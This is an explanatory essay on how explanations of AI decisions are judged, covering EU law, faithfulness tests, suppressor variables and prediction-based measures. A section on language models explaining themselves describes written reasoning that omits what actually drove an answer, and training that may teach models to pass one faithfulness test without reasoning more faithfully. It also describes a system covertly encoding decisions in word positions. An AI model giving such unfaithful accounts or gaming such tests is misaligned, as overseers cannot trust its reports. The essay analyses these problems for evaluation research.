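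Completeness changed rank the most between uses, from third of the 12 criteria for auditing to last for making a decision. Ratings depended significantly on the combination of criterion and use (p = 0.038), while the type of application made no significant difference. Someone auditing a hiring system therefore seems to want much the same from an explanation as someone auditing a credit model.

Liao and colleagues then surveyed 32 people with investing experience, recruited online, after teaching them what the criteria meant. Their ratings changed with the explanation's use in much the same way as the experts' did, but some of their overall priorities differed. For assessing what an AI system can do, they rated tailoring the explanation to the user's needs at 4.28, tied for first, while the experts rated it at 3.63, a difference that fits Miller's warning about experts.

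Both samples were small, and the participants imagined what they would want, which may not be what would help them. Liao and colleagues also deliberately left out contesting a decision, so their results support the auditor's and the developer's priorities but provide little evidence about Ruth's.

Newer evidence is indirect. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) had 13 employees of one company read step-by-step descriptions of two programs and note where they wanted an explanation. They found 105 such needs for a specialised program for designing electrical grids and 48 for Microsoft Teams. The company had only recently introduced the grid program, so the difference may reflect how well the employees knew each program as much as what it was for. The study covers software in general and didn't ask anyone to rank criteria.

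Chen and Talwalkar studied how people used explanations when matching conference papers to reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants' decisions worse, although most of those who saw them thought they helped. Participants did better with highlights that the researchers had designed for this task with an expert in peer review. Those highlights marked similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile but didn't explain the model, so the result is clearer evidence for designing for a purpose than for any kind of explanation.

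### What European law requires

Buchholz complained in 2022 that European rules demanded transparency without stating what it was for. The Court of Justice of the European Union supplied a purpose in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down. Data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. The judges noted that the word used for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version of the law and to "relevant" in the Romanian version, and they treated these meanings as complementary. They held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

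The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned from this purpose that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Giving only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual. But the customer must also be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. If Ruth lived in the EU, the sentence about her debts would probably not be enough without something like the attribution table.

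A short, clear explanation is hard to check. This mattered in the Austrian case because there were signs that the credit agency's information was false. It showed the customer to have very good credit, although the agency had actually assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert for the Austrian court wanted her to receive the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could verify the explanation. Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed material to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court may therefore receive far more information about the decision than she does.

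The EU's AI Act also gives people the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*.

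Unlike the data protection rule, Article 86 concerns the whole decision, including the part that people played in it. In Ruth's case, people at the bank chose the 20% limit, which is surely one of the decision's main elements, but none of her four explanations mentions it. Article 86(1) doesn't state a goal either. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions, which would bring the article into line with the Court's ruling.

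The Austrian social affairs ministry gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). The EU has since amended the Act, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The right is in a separate chapter on monitoring and enforcement (European Commission, *Article 86*), but it depends on a system being high-risk, so the August 2026 date is worth checking against the amended text.

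### Accuracy and deliberate simplification

The requirement that an explanation not misdescribe the model arguably doesn't change with purpose. Suppose Ruth's letter gives her debts as the reason for her refusal, when the only reason was her late payments. She would pay off her debts and be refused again, the auditor would examine the wrong input, and the developer would look for the fault in the wrong place. The Court's phrase "actually applied" also supports this requirement, as do Liao and colleagues' ratings, in which faithfulness came first overall and ranked in the top four of the 12 criteria for every use, among both experts and users.

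But people often want an explanation to be simpler than the model. One of Liao and colleagues' experts thought that leaving out details might help newcomers who are finding out what a system can do, and the researchers concluded that users in such cases will give up some faithfulness for ease of understanding. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) ask whether explanations of very complex systems should aim to be faithful and complete at all, and propose judging them by what people learn. They suggest that communicating the system's limitations may be enough for some uses.

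Much of this conflict disappears if we separate leaving things out from saying something false. A letter that names two of five inputs can be entirely true. But some useful simplifications are false. The bank might tell Ruth that every £1,000 of debt adds about 2.4 points to her risk. That gives the right total between £4,000 and £9,000, but a model made of several hundred decision trees doesn't follow a straight line, so the rule could be badly wrong for someone with debts of £30,000. LIME, a widely used explanation method, deliberately simplifies in this way by replacing a complex model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the case being explained. A true statement can also mislead, as the attribution table did when Ruth subtracted 8 from 31.

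A better version of the objection is that an explanation must not leave people with false beliefs about the model that would damage what they are trying to do. By this standard, the rule of thumb is acceptable for Ruth but not for an auditor who wants to apply it to every customer. The standard depends partly on purpose, though a letter that gives the wrong reason is still a bad explanation for all three readers. Researchers can measure how closely an explanation matches a model, but they need to know how people will use the explanation to judge which mismatches matter.

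False explanations serve some purposes. If the bank mainly wants Ruth to accept its decision without complaint, an invented but sympathetic letter might work better than an accurate one. Harding and colleagues exclude this purpose by counting only the listener's goals. But their formula has no separate penalty for falsehood, so an invented reason that happened to steer Ruth toward the right action would still score positively. The Court's standard is stricter, because an account of a procedure that the company didn't apply fails whether or not it helps the customer.

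## Measuring the explanation itself

If the bank could score Ruth's letter directly, it wouldn't have to wait to see how she uses it. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposed four such scores, to use alone or alongside experiments with users.

Rosenfeld distrusted experiments with users because researchers may design them to confirm that their own explanations work. He also objected that many post-hoc explanations follow a different logic from the model's, so when users like one or do well with it, it is unclear what the experiment has evaluated. Here he followed the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who added that if the logic is the same, the bank may as well drop the model and use the explanation to make its decisions. Rosenfeld also cited an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made people perform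 worse. That example partly weakens his case, because it shows that experiments with users can produce results researchers didn't want.

### Rosenfeld's four scores

D is the difference in performance between an unreadable system and a readable model. In Rosenfeld's example, the unreadable system detects cancer with 99.5% accuracy and the readable model with 95.5%. A hospital should choose the unreadable system only if it thinks the extra 4 percentage points of accuracy are worth the loss of transparency.

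R is the number of rules in the explanation, and F is the number of input features behind it. For both, Rosenfeld subtracts a penalty from the system's performance:

penalty = λ × (size − c)

Here size is the number of rules or features, c is the number allowed without penalty, and λ is the penalty for each one beyond that. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, an explanation with five rules has a penalty of 0.005 × 4 = 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy. For features he suggests that c might be about 7, so Ruth's table of five inputs would have no penalty.

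S is stability. To measure it, researchers make small random changes to the data, produce the explanation again and score the similarity of the two explanations from 0 to 1. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity).

R, F and S don't depend on whether the explanation is true. Suppose the bank told every refused applicant "Your postcode counted against you", although its model doesn't use postcodes. The explanation has one rule and one feature, and it never changes. Only D could show that it is false, and Rosenfeld defines D in two ways. In one place he compares the system with the logic presented as the explanation, and in another he compares it with the best readable model anyone has found, which may have nothing to do with the letter Ruth receives.

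Even the more relevant version compares accuracy when it should compare agreement. Two models with no gap between them can still disagree, although Rosenfeld calls them equivalent. If the bank's model and a short list of rules each get 90 out of 100 old loans right, but make their mistakes on different loans, they disagree about 20 applicants. If Ruth is one of the 20, the list is a false account of her refusal even though D is zero.

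Someone also has to choose λ and c. Rules can be counted objectively, but deciding how much an extra rule matters requires evidence about readers. Rosenfeld sensibly suggests using experiments with people to choose these values, so his scores can't replace such experiments.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

D fails to capture faithfulness, usually defined as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give this definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. For instance, a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend might wrongly take the accompanying reasons to be the model's own.

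In one thought experiment, a system highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the meaningful words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

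For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg exclude users' performance from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude people's ratings of explanations, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps their definitions and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. One such check is to scramble a network's learned weights and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

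The definition still doesn't specify what a model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers relied on assumptions about this that they seldom stated. Some assumed that two models that always give the same outputs must reason in the same way. Others assumed that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its outputs are similar, which would justify counting stability as evidence of faithfulness. Tests of feature attributions usually rely on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

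### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and watch the model's output. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. Take a model simple enough to check by hand:

f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c

All three inputs are 1, so the output starts at 1. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Order of removal | After one removal | After two | After three | Average |
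|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| c, b, a | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ranking with the lower average is better. In an insertion test, researchers start with every feature at 0 and put the features back, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. Restoring a, b and c in that order gives outputs of 0.6, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.83, while the reverse order gives 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which average 0.50. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for images, subtracts the deletion result from the insertion result, which gives about 0.67 for the right ranking and 0 for the reversed one.

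Researchers can run the test on any model, because they only need its outputs. But with a neural network, it is unclear what removing a feature means. If the bank sets Ruth's income to zero, it creates an applicant unlike anyone in the bank's records, and the model wasn't trained on applicants like that. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that people misinterpret explanations built or tested on such inputs. The output may partly reflect accidents of training, which Ruth would never expect her explanation to describe.

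A deletion score can depend on whether researchers replace a feature with its average value, random noise or something else. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image-recognition network, and found that the ranking changed with the replacement. They also proved that the best method can depend on the replacement even for a model that only multiplies and adds.

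The three-input model illustrates why when a is 0.1 and b and c stay at 1. Setting a to zero lowers the output by only 0.06, while setting b to zero lowers it by 0.3, so b looks more important. If we instead add the same random amount to either input, the output changes twice as much for a as for b, so a looks more important. Both results are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a researcher who wants one faithfulness score has to choose which to measure.

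Insertion scores varied much less in the same experiments, but Picard and colleagues found that this was because about 80% of the score came from the stage when the images still looked very unlike real photographs. A method could therefore score well mainly by making the image look normal again as fast as possible. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that even entirely black images can produce high confidence. Picard and colleagues designed a replacement that removes information while keeping the images more natural than the usual replacements do, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

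An older remedy is to delete the features from all the training data and retrain the model, so that inputs with gaps resemble the data it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach and acknowledged that the retrained model isn't the one being explained. If the retrained model is still accurate, the deleted features may have been unimportant, or other features may carry the same information. For example, the bank's model might rely on late payments, while a model retrained without them does equally well using debts. The test would then wrongly count against an explanation that named late payments.

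Deletion can also fail because features interact. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either high debts or late payments, and Ruth has both. Removing her debts doesn't change the decision, since her late payments are enough for a refusal, so her debts look irrelevant in the test. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raised this problem for deletion tests in general.

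These difficulties matter more because faithfulness scores often disagree about which methods are best, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) reports. The paper adds that developers can make their own method look faithful by choosing a favourable score. Confirmation bias can therefore affect which score they choose, even if it doesn't affect the calculation, though Rosenfeld believed that objective measures couldn't suffer from it.

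### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can avoid deletion if they know in advance which features the model uses, but they rarely know this for real data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that in a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline may not be the correct explanation, because the model may also rely on the background. For that study, researchers placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded picture-book scenes, trained a model to recognise the shapes and treated each shape's position as the correct explanation. This still assumes that the model used the shapes. The researchers call that assumption reasonable, and it probably is.

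The assumption failed in an earlier test, which used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The researchers concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same pictures and found that it could do well using either the background or the animal alone. An explanation that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right, but the test would have counted it as wrong.

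They designed their own test to close this gap. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and reassigned the species labels at random, so nothing in the original pictures could help a model label more than half of them correctly. Then they altered only the photographs with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A model that scores above 95% must be using the alteration. Of the 100 models they trained, 70 scored that high.

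The explanation methods did poorly on these models. SHAP did best, and when the altered area covered 40% of the image, it placed an average of 69% of its scores there, compared with about 40% for a method that placed scores at random. Nearly a third of SHAP's scores landed on parts of the image that gave the model no useful information. The results are from 2021, but the design still gives much stronger grounds for deciding which explanation is "correct" than assumptions about what the model ought to be looking at.

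Such a test can't establish how a method performs on an ordinary model. Random labels force a network to depend on a single artificial clue, whereas the bank's model combines several real ones. *AttributionLab* (2023) goes further and makes the whole setting artificial. It argues that this guarantees a valid test, but admits that the setting may look primitive beside real data. Failure under such easy conditions is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes still needs a harder test.

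### A faithful score that misleads

Haufe and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would remain if faithfulness tests worked perfectly. They point to suppressor variables, inputs that improve a prediction although they carry no information about the outcome by themselves. Here is a version of their simplest example, where y is the outcome to predict and d is a disturbance unrelated to it:

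x₁ = y + d
x₂ = d
f = x₁ − x₂ = y

Suppose a shop wants to know how much flour is in a jar. The jar weighs 800 g when full (x₁) and 300 g when empty (x₂), and the model subtracts x₂ from x₁ to get 500 g. The model's coefficient for x₂ is −1, which is a faithful explanation because the model does subtract x₂. But if the shop fills its jars without regard to their size, the weight of an empty jar alone gives no information about how much flour it will hold.

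Suppose that empty jars weigh 200 g on average. A feature attribution that uses averages as its baseline gives this jar's empty weight a score of −100 g. A customer could easily conclude that heavy jars tend to contain less flour, which is false. A deletion test wouldn't reveal the problem. If we set x₂ to zero, the model's answer jumps to 800 g, which is badly wrong, so the test confirms that x₂ is important.

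Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees that age contributed to the prediction may think that age affects the risk. Ruth's auditor could make a similar mistake with a hiring model that gives a score to sex. The model may be favouring men, or it may be correcting for a difference between men and women that is unrelated to how well they would do the job.

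SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and the weights of a simple linear model can all give importance to suppressors, so using a readable model doesn't avoid the problem. Haufe and colleagues propose requiring an explanation to mark an input as important only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for many uses of explanations, including checking a model against expert knowledge and finding out what to change in the world.

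The requirement doesn't suit every purpose. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the model uses x₂, and an explanation that left it out would lead her to break the model. Haufe and colleagues recognise that a developer may ask which inputs a model uses, and they want researchers to define a separate standard of correctness for each such question. A third option is to explain what x₂ is for: "The model subtracts the weight of the empty jar from the weight of the full one." That sentence is faithful and misleads neither reader, but whoever writes it has to know how the data came about as well as what the model calculates.

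Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar conclusion in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They examined systems in which one part selects words from a text and a second part makes a decision using only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part receives nothing else. But the first part could make the decision itself and pass it on as a code, for instance by choosing words near the start of a film review to mean "positive" and words near the end to mean "negative". The explanation would still be faithful by the accepted standard, but readers would learn nothing from the words.

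To see whether such a code was possible in practice, they trained another program to predict the systems' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one system that classified film reviews, the predictions were right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The positions therefore contained information about the decision that a reader would be unlikely to notice, though this doesn't prove that the system used them.

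### How correctness affects understanding

Most researchers who report faithfulness scores assume that higher scores mean better understanding. Baer and colleagues tested this in the experiment with highlighted graphs by varying how correct the highlighting was. Each graph contained a peak or a valley that determined the simulated AI's answer, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. Fully correct highlighting covered the stretch containing the peak or valley, but people still had to notice which it was. In the other versions, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch.

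The researchers assigned each of the 200 participants to one version. In the prediction task, guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Afterward, the researchers asked participants to describe the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Participants | Average correct predictions | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
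| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and about 8 points worse at 70% than at 85%. There was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The researchers had decided in advance that a drop of 10 points or more would matter, and they could rule out one that large. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The 85% group did 6.6 points worse, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of nearly 15 points to a slight improvement.

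Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted the AI well, which the averages don't show. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% of their predictions right. Poorer highlighting seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, and may have made little difference to those who wouldn't have worked it out anyway.

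Predicting the AI successfully didn't guarantee understanding it. In the group with fully correct highlighting, 23 people got at least 80% of their predictions right. Of these, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put an abstract pattern into words. Others may have learned to match shapes to answers without knowing what they were doing. One written answer per person isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Still, these results are a reason not to equate simulatability, how well people can predict the AI, with understanding.

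People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they predicted. With fully correct highlighting, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, where most were close to guessing, 37% still agreed. The ratings were modestly related to how well people predicted when the highlighting was fully correct, and unrelated otherwise.

Baer and colleagues' experiment has good controls, but simulating the AI made it less realistic, so nobody knows where actual explanation methods would fall on their scale. Because every participant saw some highlighting, we also can't tell whether the 55% version misled people or merely failed to help them. But a rise from 55% to 70% made no detectable difference in this experiment, which is enough to undermine the common practice of treating any rise in a faithfulness score as an improvement for users.

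### Language models explaining themselves

Suppose the bank replaced its credit model with a language model that decided on loans and wrote the letters. The letter to Ruth would then be the language model's account of its own decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reviews ways of testing such accounts and finds a weakness in each.

In a common test, researchers insert a word into the input. If the word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. For example, they could add "part-time" to Ruth's job description, and if an approval became a refusal, they would check whether the letter mentioned her working hours. Critics object that this tests only whether the answer and the letter are consistent, not whether the same internal computation produced both.

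Researchers can also alter the steps in a language model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, to see whether the answer changes. Or they can add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. However, leaving out a hint that affected the answer isn't always a sign of unfaithfulness, because the model may have had too little room to write everything down.

In 2025, researchers tried to make a model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning. They expected the answer to change if the model had relied on that step. According to Sun, a 2026 study found that unlearning irrelevant or scrambled text could also change the scores substantially. Other researchers compare the written reasoning with signals inside the network, but the signals they choose may cover only part of the computation.

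Sun and colleagues also tested whether these measures capture the same thing. They trained language models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and then checked the others. Improving on one measure often didn't improve scores on another, even when both work by altering the text of the reasoning. They conclude that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. Training may instead have taught the models to satisfy a particular test without making their reasoning more faithful. Either way, a high score on one test gives little reason to expect a high score on another.

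Part of the problem is still that there is no right answer to compare an explanation with. Researchers have begun to build tasks in which a correct output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have taken. Explanations can be checked more reliably against those steps, but so far only for those tasks, which don't include decisions like the one about Ruth's loan.

### How much faithfulness a good explanation needs

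A faithful explanation isn't necessarily good. The score for the empty jar is faithful but gives the customer a false belief about flour, and many of Baer and colleagues' participants learned little from entirely correct highlighting.

A good explanation doesn't have to be completely faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation always loses something because it approximates the model, so anyone who looks hard enough will find a case where the two differ. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and establish when a method is faithful enough for practical use. Requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out almost all post-hoc explanations, including rough ones that help people without misleading them.

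Some faithfulness does seem necessary. The best challenge to this is the imagined system that highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, which helps users even though its highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. But the system would work just as well if it showed a green light for probably right and a red light for probably wrong. Users benefit from the signal about accuracy, and the highlights add only a false account of why the model answered as it did. We can call the system useful without calling it a good explanation, though someone who equates goodness with usefulness will reject this distinction.

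How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Rosenfeld thought that almost any gap between the explanation and the system makes an explanation worthless for legal or safety purposes, but that users who want help with a decision might accept a larger gap. The bank can use a well-designed faithfulness test to reject a letter that gives Ruth the wrong reason. But if the counterfactual and the attribution table both pass, the bank can't use the test to choose between them, even though they could lead her to opposite decisions.

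## Predicting the AI's decisions as a measure

Suppose two strangers have to predict what the bank would have decided if Ruth's debts had been £4,000. One has her attribution table, subtracts the points for debts as Ruth might, and wrongly predicts a refusal. The other has the counterfactual, which states the answer, so he can answer correctly without understanding anything.

Tests like this measure simulatability. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of it, and then predicts the output after a change to the input. To find out how much the explanation contributed, researchers subtract what people manage without it:

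gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict 70 of 100 decisions correctly with explanations and 62 without, the gain is 8 percentage points.

### A prediction study step by step

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one model and one of five explanation methods. The forward test had four phases:

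1. The student studies 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The student predicts the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicts the outputs for the same new cases again.

The explanations cover only the examples, so they can't contain the answers to the test. The student has to use them to work out how the model behaves in general. The counterfactual test had two rounds. In both, the student saw a case, its correct answer and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the case. In the second round, the student also saw an explanation of the original output.

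Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so a student who always gave the correct answer would match the model only half the time. They made students answer every question. If students could have skipped questions, a method that explained only a few cases well could have scored highly on those alone.

Only two improvements were clear. LIME raised students' accuracy in predicting the income model by about 11 points, where students averaged 71% before they saw explanations. In the counterfactual test, a method that pointed to the most similar stored example raised accuracy by about 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. Showing students several kinds of explanation together produced no clear improvement. The margins of error were mostly between 8 and 13 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits.

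Hase and Bansal's experiment also had no separate control group. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but by the second test the students had also studied the examples and thought about the same cases twice. A control group would go through all four phases without seeing an explanation. If its accuracy rose by 4 points through repetition alone and the other group's rose by 11, the explanations would account for 7 of those 11 points.

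### Why a correct prediction counts as evidence

Someone who understands a system should be able to anticipate what it will do. If a loan officer believes she understands the bank's model but can't predict its decisions on the next ten applications, she is probably wrong.

Researchers can also check each prediction against the model's actual output, because the bank can run its model on any application, real or altered. They can use the same test on very different explanations. A deletion test needs a ranking of inputs, so it can't score the three similar cases, but a stranger can try to predict the bank's decisions from any of Ruth's four explanations.

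A failed prediction can also reveal what an explanation lacks. In Hase and Bansal's study, the model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method's explanation was a rule that the model would very probably rate the sentence positive as long as it contained "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the model's output after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other words were also changed. The rule covers only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

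Counterfactual prediction is close to Ruth's real task, because she wants to know what would happen if she paid off some debt. It matters less if she suspects a mistake in her record, since an explanation could reveal the mistake without helping her predict other decisions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, go further and use prediction to measure faithfulness. They reason that if an explanation reflects how the model really decides, people who read it should get better at predicting its answers in similar cases. But better predictions don't necessarily mean the explanation is faithful. Suppose the bank's model relies on late payments, but Ruth's letter gives her debts as the reason. If applicants with high debts usually pay late too, a stranger who believes the letter will predict most of the bank's decisions correctly. The test would reveal the mistake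 only if it included applicants who have high debts but pay on time, or low debts but pay late, so the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen.

Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that insert random words into the input or let a language model rewrite it freely, because the resulting cases may be irrelevant or make no sense. They also repeat an example of a question that is too far from the original. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. The observer must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which an explanation about hummingbirds would not cover.

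Even with well-chosen cases, prediction is only one sign of understanding. Baer and colleagues treat it as one of several such signs, none of which fully captures understanding. Some of their participants predicted well but described the rule incorrectly.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

Ruth's letter begins "We declined your application". If a researcher hides the bank's decision and asks people to predict it from the letter, everyone will succeed, even if a language model made up every reason in it. This problem is called leakage. LIME's explanations have it too, because they usually include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal avoided leakage in their forward test by explaining some cases and testing students on others. Researchers can't do that when they want to score the explanation of one particular output by having people predict that same output.

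*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a correction for explanations that give away the AI's answer. In one example, an AI was asked a multiple-choice question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. It chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader can pick out the AI's answer from this explanation without seeing the question.

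The correction works as follows. A simulator, which can be a person or another model, predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the case counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and take the plain average of the two:

LAS = (gain in leaking cases + gain in non-leaking cases) / 2

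Suppose the bank tests 100 letters like Ruth's, and 90 of them leak.

| Letters | Number | Correct with the letter | Correct without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 90 | 72 | +20 points |
| Not leaking | 10 | 5 | 7 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 95 | 79 | +16 points |

The ordinary gain is 16 points, but the corrected score is (20 − 20) / 2 = 0, because the ten letters that didn't give away the decision made predictions worse.

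The correction changed the results considerably. On common-sense questions like the one about marathons, Hase and colleagues found that a simulator predicted 92% of the AI's outputs when given one method's explanations and 90% when given explanations written by people. After the correction, the method scored −1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the human explanations scored 14.7. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator predicted almost 94% of outputs with another method's explanations, but the corrected score was −15.8.

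Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for the common-sense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97% of those for the sentence task. This is unsurprising, since a good reason for a conclusion often makes the conclusion obvious. They wanted to know whether an explanation adds anything beyond the answer.

The correction only partly achieves this. In the bank's example, the 20-point gain in the leaking cases could come entirely from the words "We declined". Giving the two groups equal weight stops the leaking cases from dominating the score, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the leak within those cases.

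The simulator was also a language model trained for the purpose. To check it, three of the researchers took its place for 600 cases. They agreed fairly well with the simulator about which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their gains on individual cases matched the simulator's less closely (0.29). The automated score is therefore a rough guide to how much an explanation would help a person.

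Counterfactual tests are less exposed to leakage. Mayne and colleagues show the predictor the original output whether or not it also gets the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats the output adds no information. The test must still avoid questions that the explanation answers outright, as the counterfactual did for the second stranger.

### When the predictor doesn't need the explanation

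A loan officer could predict most decisions of her bank's AI model by judging each application herself. If she and the model are both usually right, they will usually agree, so she will seem to understand the model even if its explanations are bad. Subtracting her accuracy at predicting the model's decisions without explanations from her accuracy with them corrects for this. But if she already predicts 95% of the decisions without explanations, even a perfect explanation can add only 5 percentage points.

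The problem matters more now that researchers often use language models as predictors, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an earlier study of this kind. A language model, the simulator, predicted how a separate AI would classify 20 new texts, for instance by the author's profession or emotion. Depending on the condition, the simulator first saw a description of the task, 20 examples with the AI's outputs, explanations, or some combination of these.

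The AI got half of the texts right and half wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5 on average. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored more than 0.7 when they were given only the task description and class names, without explanations or examples of the AI's behaviour.

Knowing the right answers can't account for all of this score. A simulator that matched the AI on every text the AI got right would score only 0.5 from those texts. The other 0.2 must come from texts the AI got wrong, so the simulator must have given the same wrong answer on at least 40% of them. The two systems may have learned similar habits from similar texts, or some of the "true" labels may have been doubtful. In either case, a simulator can still raise its score by making the same mistakes as the AI, even though balancing right and wrong outputs removes the advantage of solving the task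 correctly.

On IMDb film reviews, the simulators mostly just solved the task, giving the true label for nearly every review. They therefore matched the AI only about half the time, with or without explanations. Telling a simulator to imitate the AI even when it disagreed with the AI generally lowered its score.

Explanations made little difference on the other datasets too. For three of the four simulators, explanations based on concepts found inside the AI's network added roughly one to three points, and written rationales gave no reliable improvement. The fourth simulator generally did worse with explanations. In one comparison, the AI used short biographies to classify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against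 "dentist". Simulators averaged 0.712 with both, even though the first is obviously more informative.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task. They do not claim that the simulators make no use of the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little new information. Gains were clearest on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators are less able to predict the AI's decisions without an explanation.

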